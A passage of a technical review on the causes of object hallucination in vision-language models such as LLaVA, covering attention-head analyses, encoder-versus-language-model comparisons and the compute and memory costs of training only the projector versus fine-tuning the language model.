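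How well a model's internal states predict hallucination also depends on the task. *VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on the outputs of all the attention heads to predict whether a model's output was a hallucination. For LLaVA-1.5, the detector gave a hallucination a higher risk score than a correct output 96.5% of the time on POPE's yes/no questions, but only 75.2% of the time on captions of COCO images, where guessing would give 50% on either task. The idea that the model "knows" the truth internally therefore has much better support for yes/no questions than for captions.

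### Attention heads linked to hallucination

Each of Vicuna-7B's 32 layers contains two modules that add their outputs to a token's state. The attention module brings in information from earlier tokens through 32 heads, each of which assigns its own weights to those tokens. The feed-forward module then transforms each token's state separately.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured how much each module contributes to hallucinated words. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 1,500 COCO images and marked the objects that were not in the labels. They then set the output of one module at a time to zero and recomputed the probability of each marked word. The influence of a component c is

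I(c) = average over hallucinated words of [P(word) − P(word without c)].

Suppose the model gives the word "remote" a probability of 40%, but 35% when one module is switched off. That module's influence on the word is then 5 percentage points. On average, attention modules had 3.5 times the influence of feed-forward modules, although they have half as many weights.

A head that matters for every word would also get a high score, even if it had nothing to do with hallucination. Yang and colleagues therefore subtracted each head's influence on correct object words from its influence on hallucinated ones. They call the heads with the largest difference "hallucination heads". Most of the top 20, out of 1,024, are in the middle and later layers.

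These heads give 4.75 times as much attention weight to text as to the image, not counting the fixed system prompt. The heads at the other end of the ranking divide their weight much more evenly between the two. A hallucination head can therefore pass on "couch" and "cup" from the caption generated so far, with little from the image to counter them.

The pattern appears to come from the original language model. Yang and colleagues ran the same text through Vicuna-7B without an image and compared its attention weights with LLaVA's. The cosine similarity was 0.84 for the top hallucination head and 0.63 for the top head at the other end of the ranking. They also repeated LLaVA's instruction tuning and tracked the attention weights over about 5,000 training steps. The top three hallucination heads changed noticeably more slowly than the top three in the comparison group, even though the training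 could update every weight in the language model.

Interventions support the causal claim. Reducing the weight on text tokens in the hallucination heads lowered CHAIR, but doing the same in random heads did not. Increasing the weight on image tokens didn't help. Yang and colleagues then set the text weights of the 20 heads to zero whenever those weights exceeded a threshold. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 51.8% to 29.6% for LLaVA and from 40.6% to 35.2% for MiniGPT-4. LLaVA's score on MM-Vet, a test of varied visual tasks, rose from 31.4 to 34.3, so the change did not damage the model in general. However, Yang and colleagues report these CHAIR scores without coverage, so some of the drop could come from captions that mention fewer objects.

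### Attention or feed-forward layers

In *FADE*, Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same model. They took 50 questions from the adversarial part of POPE and tracked the right answer's score through the layers by applying the output layer to the state before and after each module, as if the model had to answer at that point. A module's contribution is the change it makes to the right answer's score minus the change it makes to the wrong answer's score.

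| LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers | Attention, all layers | Feed-forward, all layers | Feed-forward, layers 16–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 right | +1.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |
| 10 wrong | +0.8 | −2.0 | −3.5 |

Attention favored the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. The feed-forward modules, especially in layers 16 to 22, pushed toward the wrong answer. Guo and colleagues conclude that attention reliably gathers visual evidence and that the feed-forward modules introduce the language prior.

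The second row rests on only ten answers. Its negative total is expected, because the contributions of all modules add up to the overall change in the gap between the two scores, and a wrong answer is one where that gap ends up negative. The new information is which module turns negative, but Guo and colleagues picked out layers 16 to 22 after seeing the results. For the right answers, those layers contribute +8.4 and all feed-forward layers together contribute only +1.7, so the remaining ones must contribute about −6.7. With swings this large in both directions, ten cases can't reliably single out a group of layers.

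The effect of weakening the feed-forward modules is also small. When Guo and colleagues scaled down the feed-forward output of layer 18 by 60%, LLaVA's average F1 on POPE rose from 85.97 to 86.31. When they halved the output of layer 17, F1 fell to 85.77. For captions, they removed the feed-forward output of one layer at a time, from layer 10 to layer 21. The share of captions with a hallucinated object rose for nine of the twelve layers. It was 49.8% for the unchanged model, 54.0% with layer 18's output removed and 60.0% with layer 16's removed. Removing layer 20's output gave the lowest share, 46.6%, but coverage fell from 80.6% to 78.7%. If the feed-forward modules in this range mainly added false expectations, removing them should have helped more often. On a newer model, InternVL3-8B, the method raised the share from 29.2% to 31.0%.

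Part of the disagreement comes from what the two methods measure. Yang and colleagues measure the full effect of removing a module, including its effects on later layers. Guo and colleagues measure only what a module adds directly to the score. Suppose an attention head passes "couch" and "cup" to the last token, and a later feed-forward module turns this combination into a higher score for "remote". Removing the head would lower the score, so the first method would attribute the error to attention. The second would attribute it to the feed-forward module, which raises the score directly. The tasks also differ, since a caption offers much more earlier text to draw on than a yes/no question.

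A positive total for attention can also hide a conflict within it. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, split the output of each head into the part that comes from visual tokens and the part that comes from text tokens. Because a head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, the two parts add up exactly:

O = O_visual + O_text.

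Cheng and colleagues then estimated how the model's score for its current answer would change without the visual part or the text part of each head's output. In some heads the visual part lowers a word's score while the text part raises it, as one would expect for a hallucination. A head can also give the image much weight while its visual part has little effect on the answer, because the effect also depends on what the head passes on from the image tokens. When they reduced only the text part in heads with such conflicts, hallucinations fell across five benchmarks. Guo and colleagues' figure of +0.8 is a sum over all heads and both parts, so some heads could still have strong text parts that favor the wrong answer.

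### When the image contradicts what the model knows

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman et al., 2026) tested five models on direct conflicts between an image and stored knowledge, using 469 images of everyday objects in the wrong color, such as a blue strawberry. For each image, the models had to say either what color the object was in the picture or what color it usually is.

The models named the color in the picture at least 86% of the time. When asked for an object's usual color, they did well with normal images, but their accuracy fell to between 17.7% and 55.7% with recolored ones. LLaVA-1.6-7B's accuracy fell from 94.7% with normal images of strawberries and other objects to 21.7% with recolored ones. It usually gave the color in the image, even though the question required general knowledge.

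To find the parts responsible, Lietzow and colleagues selected images for which a model correctly answered both questions, one about the usual color and one about the color in the picture. They copied internal states from one question to the other to see which components changed the answer. Only 2.5–4.8% of the attention heads had a strong effect, mostly in the second half of the network. Switching these heads off changed 68–96% of the answers about the usual color to the color in the picture, but changed only 0.8–7.5% of the answers about the picture. The feed-forward modules had a similar but much weaker effect, and Lietzow and colleagues describe them as amplifiers. These results agree better with Yang and colleagues' account than with Guo and colleagues'.

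The model usually followed the image in this experiment, which seems to contradict the idea that language priors override the image. Priors could still do so when an object is absent, because a blue strawberry gives the model clear evidence of a particular color, while a couch with no remote on it gives nothing comparable. The experiment also tested only colors, and most of the questions specified which source to use. It shows that a few attention heads can bring stored knowledge into an answer, but not whether the same heads cause object hallucinations, which remains untested.

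### The encoder against the language model

Ren and colleagues tested the image encoder, CLIP, on the questions from the random part of POPE that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly. CLIP matched each image against the phrase "A photo of a [object]" and answered 83.0% of the questions correctly, with a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 98.3%. They conclude that the encoder can detect the objects and that the language model is the main cause of the errors.

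These figures imply something else about the errors. Let p be the share of questions about objects that are present. CLIP's correct "yes" answers then make up 0.983p of the total, and its precision implies that wrong "yes" answers make up 0.191p. Accuracy is the sum of the correct answers of both kinds:

0.983p + (1 − p − 0.191p) = 0.830, so p ≈ 0.82.

About 82% of LLaVA's errors were objects it had missed. A program that always answered "yes" would have been right on 82% of the questions, almost as often as CLIP. On the remaining 18%, where LLaVA had named an absent object, CLIP was right only about 15% of the time. For invented objects, this test is evidence against the encoder, or at least against CLIP's way of matching images to text.

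For the language model, Ren and colleagues compared two sets of output probabilities, p_m with the image and p_u with the text alone. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p_m ‖ p_u) = Σ p_m(y) log [p_m(y) / p_u(y)],

which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ. The average was 1.20 for correct answers and 0.46 for wrong ones. When LLaVA makes a mistake, then, the image has changed its output less than usual. A strong prior would produce this result, but so would an encoder that recorded little about the object, because the model would then have to rely on the text. The comparison shows that the image had little influence on the wrong answers and leaves open why.

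The divergence also tends to fall as an answer gets longer. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of open questions about images, it dropped from 1.36 for the first token to 0.42 for the thirteenth. Many later tokens are words like "of" and "the", which the text largely determines, but the trend fits the finding that longer descriptions contain more hallucinations.

Ren and colleagues used the difference between the two outputs to correct the model. With l_m and l_u as the word scores with and without the image, they replaced l_m by

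l_m + α(l_m − l_u),

which favors words that the image makes more likely. In the version that adjusts α for each token, accuracy on the random COCO questions rose from 83.3% to 87.1%. Their baseline, however, picks words at random according to their probabilities. Guo and colleagues measured 88.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B when it simply takes the highest-scoring word each time. The correction makes the output probabilities more concentrated, so part of the improvement may come from less randomness in the choice of words, and the gain is weak evidence that language priors caused the original errors.

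### Varying the language model, the encoder and the training

If the language model causes hallucinations, replacing it should change how often they occur. *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares existing models that differ in their language model, image encoder or the training that connects the two. Its benchmark, CoSimUE, has 512 pairs of images, each with a question whose correct answer is "yes" for one image and "no" for the other. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both images. In co-occurrence pairs, an image generator changed objects that usually appear together. In similarity pairs, it made small random changes to the picture.

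| What changed | Model | Co-occurrence pairs | Similarity pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B to Vicuna-13B | LLaVA-1.6 | 61.0% → 62.4% | 71.8% → 71.8% |
| Vicuna-7B to Mistral-7B | LLaVA-1.6 | 61.0% → 62.6% | 71.8% → 72.2% |
| CLIP to CLIP with higher resolution | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33.7% → 34.9% | 44.6% → 47.7% |
| LoRA to full fine-tuning | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 22.2% → 28.9% | 34.2% → 35.6% |
| Pretraining only to LoRA | mPLUG-Owl | 6.8% → 17.5% | 17.8% → 25.3% |
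| LoRA to full fine-tuning | mPLUG-Owl | 17.5% → 27.2% | 25.3% → 33.3% |

A different language model of the same kind makes little difference. The gain from Vicuna-13B is about five co-occurrence pairs, which could easily be chance. The larger version of LLaVA-1.5 does worse than the 7B version, getting 28.9% of the co-occurrence pairs right compared with 34.9%. The largest gain from a bigger language model was in InstructBLIP, where the co-occurrence score rose from 9.2% to 24.0%.

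Training more of the weights has a more consistent effect. In their abstract, He and colleagues credit better language models with reducing co-occurrence errors, but in their conclusion they credit better training of the connection between image and text. The scores mostly support the explanation in their conclusion.

The comparisons don't isolate the effect of training more weights, though. The pretraining-only version of mPLUG-Owl was also trained on less data than the others, so its low score can't be due only to the number of trained weights. Many of the low scores also reflect a tendency to answer "yes". LLaVA-1.5-13B answered "yes" 84% of the time and gave the same answer to both images in 71% of the pairs, which always counts as a failure. Full fine-tuning may have helped partly by weakening this tendency. The largest improvement in the study, from 34.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 61.0% for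 LLaVA-1.6-7B on co-occurrence pairs, came with both higher resolution and better instruction data.

### What a frozen language model can and cannot correct

With a frozen language model, the score of a word w is

s_w = W_w · f(V, t),

where V stands for the visual tokens and t for the text so far. The function f covers all the layers of the language model, and W_w is the row of the output layer for the word. Training the projector changes V but leaves f and W as they are. It can't reduce the text weights of a hallucination head directly or lower the score that the output layer gives to "TV" after "remote". It can only supply visual tokens that lead the same computation to a different result.

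Training only the projector and adapters should work best when the image contains clear evidence that the model isn't using. Most of LLaVA's errors on POPE's random questions are missed objects, and better visual tokens could make those objects easier to recognize. The experiment with recolored objects also suggests that clear visual evidence often overrides stored knowledge without any change to the language model.

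Invented objects in long captions are a harder case because the text so far has more influence on later words, and the hallucination heads give most of their weight to that text. Yang and colleagues found that increasing the weight on image tokens in these heads didn't help, so stronger visual tokens may not help much there either, though the projector could still act through the other heads. Results from He and colleagues for LLaVA-1.5-13B also suggest that the language model is at fault, since full fine-tuning improved on LoRA by 6.7 points for co-occurrence pairs but only 1.4 points for similarity pairs.

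If a model answers "yes" too often, training the projector could also raise its POPE scores simply by making "no" more likely, though recall would fall.

Unfreezing the language model doesn't guarantee that it will hallucinate less. LLaVA's instruction tuning could change every weight, yet the top hallucination heads changed slowly. The training examples and the loss have to favor changing those heads. A small adapter placed after an attention or feed-forward module in a frozen language model can also counteract a language prior, by altering the module's output while the original weights stay the same.

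## What freezing the language model saves in compute, memory and time

Compared with full fine-tuning, training only the projector saves about a third of the computation and most of the memory needed for the weights. It doesn't save more computation, even though the projector has only about 0.3% of the model's weights, because the error signal still has to pass back through the frozen language model.

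### Operations in a training step

Most of the computation in a language model is multiplying vectors by weight matrices. For each token, a layer with weight matrix W turns an input vector x into y = Wx, which takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. A forward pass through N weights therefore takes about 2N operations per token, the estimate used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

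Training then works backward from the loss. Let g_y be the gradient of the loss with respect to y, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each number in y. A layer can use it for two separate computations:

- g_x = Wᵀ g_y is the gradient for the layer's input. It carries the error signal back to the layer before.
- g_W = g_y xᵀ is the gradient for the layer's weights. The optimizer uses it to update W.

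Each of these also costs two operations per weight and token, as the derivation in *TESSERA v2* (2026) shows. For T tokens, full fine-tuning therefore costs

2NT (forward) + 2NT (input gradients) + 2NT (weight gradients) = 6NT.

According to *Efficient Distributed MLLM Training with Cornstarch* (Jang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a layer computes g_W only if its own weights are trainable, and g_x only if there are trainable weights before it. The projector comes before all 32 layers of the language model, so training it requires g_x from each of them even though they are frozen, for a total of about 4NT. If only the output layer is trainable, the error signal stops there because that layer comes last, and the cost is about 2NT. The image encoder comes before the projector, so a frozen encoder only has to run forward.

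Suppose the language model has N = 7 billion weights and the training set has 5,000 examples, each with 700 tokens, of which 576 are visual. The total number of training tokens, T, is then 3.5 million, and 2NT is 2 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3.5 × 10⁶) = 4.9 × 10¹⁶ operations.

| Trainable part | Cost per pass over the data | Operations in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | 6NT | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ |
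| LoRA, rank 8, in every layer | slightly over 4NT | 9.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Projector | about 4NT | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Output layer | about 2NT | 4.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Projector, with a loss that bypasses the language model | encoder and projector only | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

The last row is for a loss that compares the projected image directly with the word vectors of its caption. Nearly all of its compute is the encoder's forward pass, which takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations. The other rows exclude this pass because it would add only 1–4% to their totals.

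According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning of a square matrix of width d takes 3d² multiply-adds per token, while LoRA at rank r takes 2d² + 6dr. At a width of 4,096, LoRA takes 67% as many multiply-adds as full fine-tuning at rank 8 and 73% at rank 128. Freezing the language model completely and training only the projector thus saves little more computation than low-rank LoRA.

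These counts leave out the operations that compare tokens with each other in the attention modules. *CWM* (2025) counts these as 6SdL operations per token in full training, where S is the sequence length, d the model width and L the number of layers. They add 1.3% in the example, and would add less than 6% even for a sequence of 3,000 tokens, which a model that splits images into several tiles can reach.

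### Measured training times

Jing and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B's projector with and without running the language model, using four A100 GPUs. The first training stage, with the usual captioning loss, took 6 hours. A separate stage, with a loss that compared projected images with caption vectors, took 12 minutes because it used only the encoder, the projector and the language model's table of word vectors. The captioning stage therefore took 30 times as long, compared with the roughly 40 times expected from the operation count for short captions. Image loading and other fixed overhead may explain the difference.

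Jing and colleagues ran the 12-minute stage first and then both normal stages, including the 6-hour one, so total training time rose slightly. A loss that bypasses the language model takes little compute, but it gives the projector no information about how the language model uses the visual tokens.

Instruction tuning, which also updates the language model, took 24 hours. Most of the increase from 6 hours did not come from unfreezing. The second stage of LLaVA-1.5 normally has 19% more examples, and its compute per token is 6N instead of 4N. Together, these two differences would raise the time from 6 hours to about 11. Longer texts probably explain much of the rest.

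Training time also depends on the position of the trainable weights when all of them are inside the language model. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, trained Llama-2-7B with PaCA, which updates selected columns of the existing weight matrices and adds no modules. Training all 32 layers this way took 6 hours and 4 minutes. Training only the top three quarters of the layers took 87% as long, and training only the top half took 71% as long. Jang and colleagues' rule predicts 87.5% and 75%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 52.0% with either all layers or the top three quarters trained, but 47.1% with only the top half.

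LoRA often saves no time, even though it requires fewer operations. On an A100 GPU with 512-token sequences, Ko measured 177 milliseconds for a forward and backward pass in full fine-tuning of GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) and 222 milliseconds with LoRA. Ko attributes the slowdown to the GPU having to process the small LoRA matrices one after another, which leaves much of its capacity idle. *LoRAFusion* (2025) attributes it to memory traffic. Adding LoRA to a frozen 4,096 × 4,096 layer slowed the forward pass by about 40% and the backward pass by about 36%, and the GPU moved 2.64 times as much data. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that LoRA processed about 15% fewer tokens per second than full fine-tuning, though the LoRA implementation it used could probably be made faster.

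Training only the projector avoids this problem because the language model's layers run without added parts, so training time should come closer to the predicted two thirds. Measurements in *TimelyFreeze* (2026), which describes a system for freezing weights while training on several GPUs, support this. The time for the backward pass fell in proportion to the share of frozen weights. The fitted lines suggest that freezing all the weights would reduce the backward pass to 43–54% of its original time on three of the four groups of layers, close to the half predicted by the operation count.

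Results can be less favorable on large clusters. Jang and colleagues trained only the projectors of models with a vision encoder, an audio encoder and a language model on 24 GPUs. The backward pass through the frozen encoders took 1 to 4 milliseconds per group of layers, almost nothing compared with their forward pass. For the frozen language model, the backward pass took 3.4 to 10.7 times as long as the forward pass. Based on the number of operations alone, it should take about as long as the forward pass, or twice as long if it has to repeat the forward computation. The extra time may come from data transfer between GPUs and the special attention code.

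How the software divides the model among GPUs also affects training time. Common training software divides it as if the backward pass took twice as long as the forward pass in every part of the model, which gives some GPUs too much work when parts are frozen. In one configuration, accounting for the frozen parts when dividing the model reduced the time per training step from 173 to 70 seconds.

### Memory for the weights

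Freezing saves proportionally more memory than computation. Most models train with Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every trainable weight, one of its gradient and one of the squared gradient. *ZeRO* (2019) gives the usual accounting, which *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still follows:

| Stored for each weight | Trainable | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
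| Weight, 16-bit | 2 bytes | 2 bytes |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 bytes | – |
| More precise copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 bytes | – |
| Two running averages, 32-bit | 8 bytes | – |
| Total | 16 bytes | 2 bytes |

Fully fine-tuning a language model with 7 billion weights needs 112 GB of memory, more than an 80 GB data-center GPU can hold. The same model needs 14 GB when frozen. Training the projector's 21 million weights adds 0.34 GB, and the frozen image encoder adds another 0.6 GB. Training the output layer instead of the projector would add about 1.8 GB to the 14 GB.

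QLoRA, a variant of LoRA, shrinks the frozen weights further by storing them in 4 bits each, which reduces 14 GB to about 3.5 GB. The GPU converts the weights back to a higher precision before each multiplication, so the number of operations does not fall. Rounding the weights also slightly changes the model's output. Ordinary full fine-tuning can't store its weights this way because most updates are smaller than the step between two 4-bit values.

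Several training runs can also share one frozen model. *PLoRA* (2025) describes a system that trains many LoRA modules at once on the same base model. On Qwen-2.5-7B with 4-bit weights, it was 4.72 times as fast as training a single module with QLoRA. In principle, researchers comparing projector settings could also train several projectors at once on one frozen model.

### Memory for activations

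The forward pass also produces intermediate results, called activations, and the backward pass needs many of them. Their size depends on the batch size and the number of tokens per example, so freezing the weights doesn't remove them.

Freezing the language model somewhat reduces the activations that training has to store. A matrix multiplication needs its input to compute the gradient for its weights, but not to compute the gradient it passes back to earlier layers, so a frozen one doesn't have to keep its input. Attention modules and nonlinear functions still have to keep theirs, because their gradients depend on the input's value. Training only the output layer avoids storing activations for the layers below it, since no gradient passes through them.

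Checkpointing reduces memory use but adds computation. The GPU keeps only some activations, such as the input to each layer, and recomputes the others during the backward pass. In the example above, the inputs to all 32 layers take up only about 180 MB per training example. The operation count in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) shows that recomputation adds roughly one forward pass. Full fine-tuning then takes 8NT operations and projector training takes 6NT, so freezing saves a quarter of the computation instead of a third. Training only the output layer still takes about 2NT because it does not need checkpointing.

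A frozen image encoder also produces the same features for an image every time, so they can be computed once and stored. For LLaVA-1.5 they take up 1.2 MB per image, or 6 GB for 5,000 images. If training still runs the language model, storing them saves less than 2% of the computation in each later pass over the data. It saves much more with a loss that bypasses the language model, where the encoder accounts for about 80% of the computation. When only the output layer is trained, the language model's final states never change either, so they can also be stored. This would take about 29 GB for all 3.5 million tokens, and later passes could then skip the language model's layers entirely. Neither method works if training randomly crops or recolors the images each time.

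### Measurements on LLaVA-NeXT-7B

Li and colleagues trained only the output layer to correct "yes" answers about masked objects, and compared the resources this took with those needed for two other kinds of training. They used LLaVA-NeXT-7B (also called LLaVA-1.6-7B) and 10,000 training instructions.

| Training | Trainable weights | GPU memory | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6.7 billion | 77 GB | 26 |
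| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.02 billion | 52 GB | 26 |
| Output layer only | 0.13 billion | 28 GB | 10 |

The output layer took 10 GPU-hours to train, close to the 8.7 expected from the operation count, which is a third of the 26 for full fine-tuning. LoRA should have taken about 17 GPU-hours but took as long as full fine-tuning, consistent with the slowdowns that Ko and others measured.

The absolute times Li and colleagues report are much higher than expected. If the 6-hour stage of Jing and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5's standard 558,000 image-caption pairs, their GPUs performed roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per GPU-hour. At that rate, one pass of full fine-tuning over 10,000 examples of 700 tokens would take less than one GPU-hour. LLaVA-NeXT divides images into several parts and so has more visual tokens, but this alone can hardly explain an increase from one hour to 26. Li and colleagues don't report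 the GPU type or how many passes they made over the data. The ratios between the three methods are therefore more informative than the hours.

Full fine-tuning used less memory than the accounting above predicts. At 16 bytes per weight, 6.7 billion weights need 107 GB before any activations, yet the measured total is 77 GB. There are three common ways to get below the estimate:

- **Lower precision.** According to *M+Adam* (2026), Adam needs 10 bytes per weight if it keeps the running averages in 16 bits, and 8 if it keeps the weights in 16 bits too. That would be 67 GB or 54 GB.
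- **Several GPUs.** The training software can divide the weights, gradients and optimizer data among n GPUs, so that each holds 16/n bytes per weight, as *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy* (2023) explains. With two GPUs, each would hold 54 GB.
- **Main memory.** *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) describes a method that keeps the 32-bit copy of the weights and the running averages in the computer's main memory. At most 4 bytes per weight remain on the GPU, or 27 GB.

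Li and colleagues don't specify which of these they used. Lower precision alone doesn't explain the numbers, because even at 8 bytes per trainable weight, LoRA should have saved about 40 GB, and the difference in the table is only 25 GB. The runs probably differed in other ways too, such as batch size or the number of GPUs.

The weights account for only about 14 GB of the 52 GB that LoRA uses. Li and colleagues attribute LoRA's high memory use to the activations and gradients stored across the layers. Activation memory grows with batch size, so LoRA saves a smaller share of memory on larger batches. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* reports savings of only about 15% for larger batches on eight GPUs.

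LoRA is a reasonable guide to the memory and time needed to train the projector alone, which Li and colleagues did not do. LoRA has 20 million trainable weights, about as many as the projector of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the error signal has to travel through the same layers. In the same setup, training only the projector would probably need around 50 GB of memory or somewhat less, and between 17 and 26 GPU-hours. Moving the trainable weights from the projector to the output layer would save far more than replacing LoRA with projector training.

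### Costs that move to inference

Some methods reduce hallucination without training by doing extra computation for every answer. This computation adds up with use, whereas training is done only once. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured several of these methods in *ONLY*, using LLaVA-1.5 to describe images in up to 128 tokens on a single GPU.

| Method | Extra work for each answer | Time per answer | GPU memory | Captions with a hallucinated object |
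|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | none | 3.47 s | 14.9 GB | 55.0% |
| ONLY | one extra attention layer | 3.70 s | 15.0 GB | 49.8% |
| VCD | second pass with a distorted image | 6.97 s | 15.7 GB | 54.4% |
| M3ID | second pass without the image | 7.05 s | 15.6 GB | 54.4% |
| Woodpecker | other models check and correct the answer | 10.68 s | 22.2 GB | 57.6% |
| HALC | comparison of several views of each object | 22.61 s | 23.1 GB | 51.0% |
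| OPERA | search over several candidate texts, with backtracking | 24.70 s | 22.7 GB | 52.6% |

A second pass doubles the time, and the slowest method takes seven times as long as the unchanged model. For captions of this length, most of the methods improve little on the unchanged model, and Woodpecker does worse. Wan and colleagues are testing their own method, ONLY, and they don't report coverage. They give two different figures for M3ID, 54.4% in this comparison and 56.6% in their main comparison of captions.

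Such a method can quickly use up the computation it saves in training. A second pass over 700 tokens takes 9.8 × 10¹² operations. After 5,000 answers of that length, the extra passes have used 4.9 × 10¹⁶ operations, as many as freezing the language model saved in the case with 5,000 training examples. After 15,000 answers, they have used as many as full fine-tuning. A research group that only wants to run a benchmark may never generate that many answers, but a public service could exceed that number within a day.

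PATCH, the virtual-token method of Shang and colleagues, uses detection results, so an object detector also has to process each new image before the model can answer. If the detector shares the model's image encoder, as in their experiment with MiniGPT-v2, only the detection head is extra. The detected objects lengthen the prompt too. For a model with 7 billion weights, 50 additional tokens require about 7 × 10¹¹ operations, or 7% of the number needed to process a 700-token prompt.

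Retraining the projector or the output layer adds no computation or memory at inference, because the new weights replace the old ones. LoRA adds none either if the product of its two small matrices is added to the frozen matrix after training. Adapters with a nonlinear function between their matrices can't be merged this way, so they remain separate steps. Virtual tokens also add computation, because they make every input slightly longer.

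Keeping a LoRA module separate can still be worthwhile for a service that offers several versions of a model. Thinking Machines notes that one server can hold many LoRA modules in memory alongside a single copy of the base model. The same applies to retrained projectors, which take up about 42 MB each, whereas every fully fine-tuned version of the language model needs 14 GB.

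## Why many methods retrain the language model

Training only the projector is cheaper than full fine-tuning, yet most methods for reducing hallucination still change the language model, often with LoRA. There are three main arguments for doing so:

- The language model chooses the wrong word, so training should change the weights that make the choice.
- A projector can change only what the language model receives, not what the language model does with it.
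- Visual and text tokens need similar internal states in the deep layers of the language model, and training the projector can't bring this about.

Several experiments, including those that found hallucination heads, have traced wrong words to the language model. But clearer visual tokens might still prevent some of these errors without changing the language model's weights.

LLaVA's projector receives neither the question nor the caption generated so far. For a given image, it produces the same 576 visual tokens whatever the user asks, and these tokens stay the same throughout the answer. The projector therefore has to make "remote" unlikely without receiving the words that come before it, such as "with a cup and a". LoRA can change how the language model responds to those words. InstructBLIP's Q-Former is less restricted than LLaVA's projector because it receives the user's instruction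 along with the image features, but it doesn't receive the answer so far either.

### VILA's experiment with a frozen language model

The argument about deep layers comes from *VILA* (2023), a study of how to train vision-language models. Its experiments started from Llama-2-7B and had three stages. The first trained only the projector, the second was pretraining on 25 million images from web pages with their surrounding text, and the third was instruction tuning. *VILA* froze or trained the language model in the last two stages and compared the results on two question-answering tests and two captioning tests. The question-answering tests are scored by accuracy and the captioning tests by CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions and can exceed 100.

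| Language model in pretraining | Language model in instruction tuning | Projector | Average score, no examples in the prompt | Average score, four examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozen | frozen | Transformer block | 13.4 | 37.5 |
| frozen | trained | Transformer block | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| trained | trained | Transformer block | 66.8 | 68.8 |
| trained | trained | single matrix | 68.7 | 70.9 |

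Training only the projector throughout gave very poor results, even with a larger projector than LLaVA's. Part of the problem may have been the form of the answers. With four solved examples in the prompt, the CIDEr score on COCO captions rose from 17.4 to 60.2. The examples contained nothing about the new image, so the visual tokens must have held more information than the model used when it answered without examples.

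The score of 13.4 is also weak evidence about methods that retrain the projector of a finished model, because VILA's frozen language model had never been trained on visual tokens. LLaVA-1.5's language model learned to process them during instruction tuning, and freezing it afterwards preserves that ability.

Even a language model that stays frozen from the start can do well on questions about objects. BLIP-2, which trains a Q-Former for a frozen language model, scores 85.3 on POPE in *VILA*'s comparison, close to LLaVA-1.5-7B's average of 85.9. But BLIP-2 used 129 million image-text pairs, about 100 times as many examples as LLaVA-1.5, and does much worse on varied questions, scoring 41.0 on VQAv2 against LLaVA-1.5's 78.5.

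The VILA researchers compared visual and text states in each layer to explain why training the language model helps. They used the Chamfer distance, which pairs each vector with its nearest neighbor in the other set and averages the distances. From the second row of the table to the fourth, the visual and text states in the deeper layers became more similar, and the scores with four examples rose. They concluded that a vision-language model needs this similarity in its deeper layers to learn from examples in its prompt.

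This is weaker support for retraining the language model against hallucination, because the experiment didn't measure hallucination and found only a correlation across three models. The second and third models also have the same average score without examples, 66.8, although their deep layers differ in similarity. POPE, CHAIR and AMBER give the model no examples, so they resemble the condition in which deeper matching made no difference. Jing and colleagues raised the similarity between images and captions at the input, and hallucination scores hardly changed.

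### Instruction tuning on corrected data

The most direct way to retrain a model is to continue instruction tuning with better examples. This keeps the loss from LLaVA's second stage and changes only the data.

*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) attributes hallucination partly to training data in which the right answer is almost always "yes". For the paper, GPT-4 wrote 400,000 instructions, called LRV-Instruction, from detailed human annotations of images. Some instructions mention an absent object, give a real object a wrong attribute, or contain a false fact about a person or event, and the correct answer points out the mistake. Answers are limited to 30 words because long synthetic answers tend to include details that aren't in the image. Ten annotators checked 500 examples and found only 85% of the answers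 acceptable.

Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of positive and negative instructions in the training data. A model trained only on positive instructions got less than 10% of the negative ones right, and one trained only on negative instructions got 10% of the positive ones right. A model trained on equal numbers of both got 92% of the positive instructions and over 80% of the negative ones right.

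Liu, Lin and colleagues trained different parts of two models on the data. In MiniGPT-4, which has a frozen Q-Former followed by a single matrix, they trained only the matrix. In mPLUG-Owl, they trained the language model with LoRA and froze the image encoder and the module that connects it to the language model. They tested both models on MME, a benchmark with 14 kinds of yes/no questions about images.

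| MME result | MiniGPT-4, one projector matrix trained | mPLUG-Owl, LoRA in the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Perception score | 616 → 896 | 967 → 1,299 |
| Cognition score | 233 → 296 | 276 → 328 |
| Accuracy when "yes" is correct | 53% → 58% | 62% → 69% |
| Accuracy when "no" is correct | 54% → 68% | 55% → 78% |

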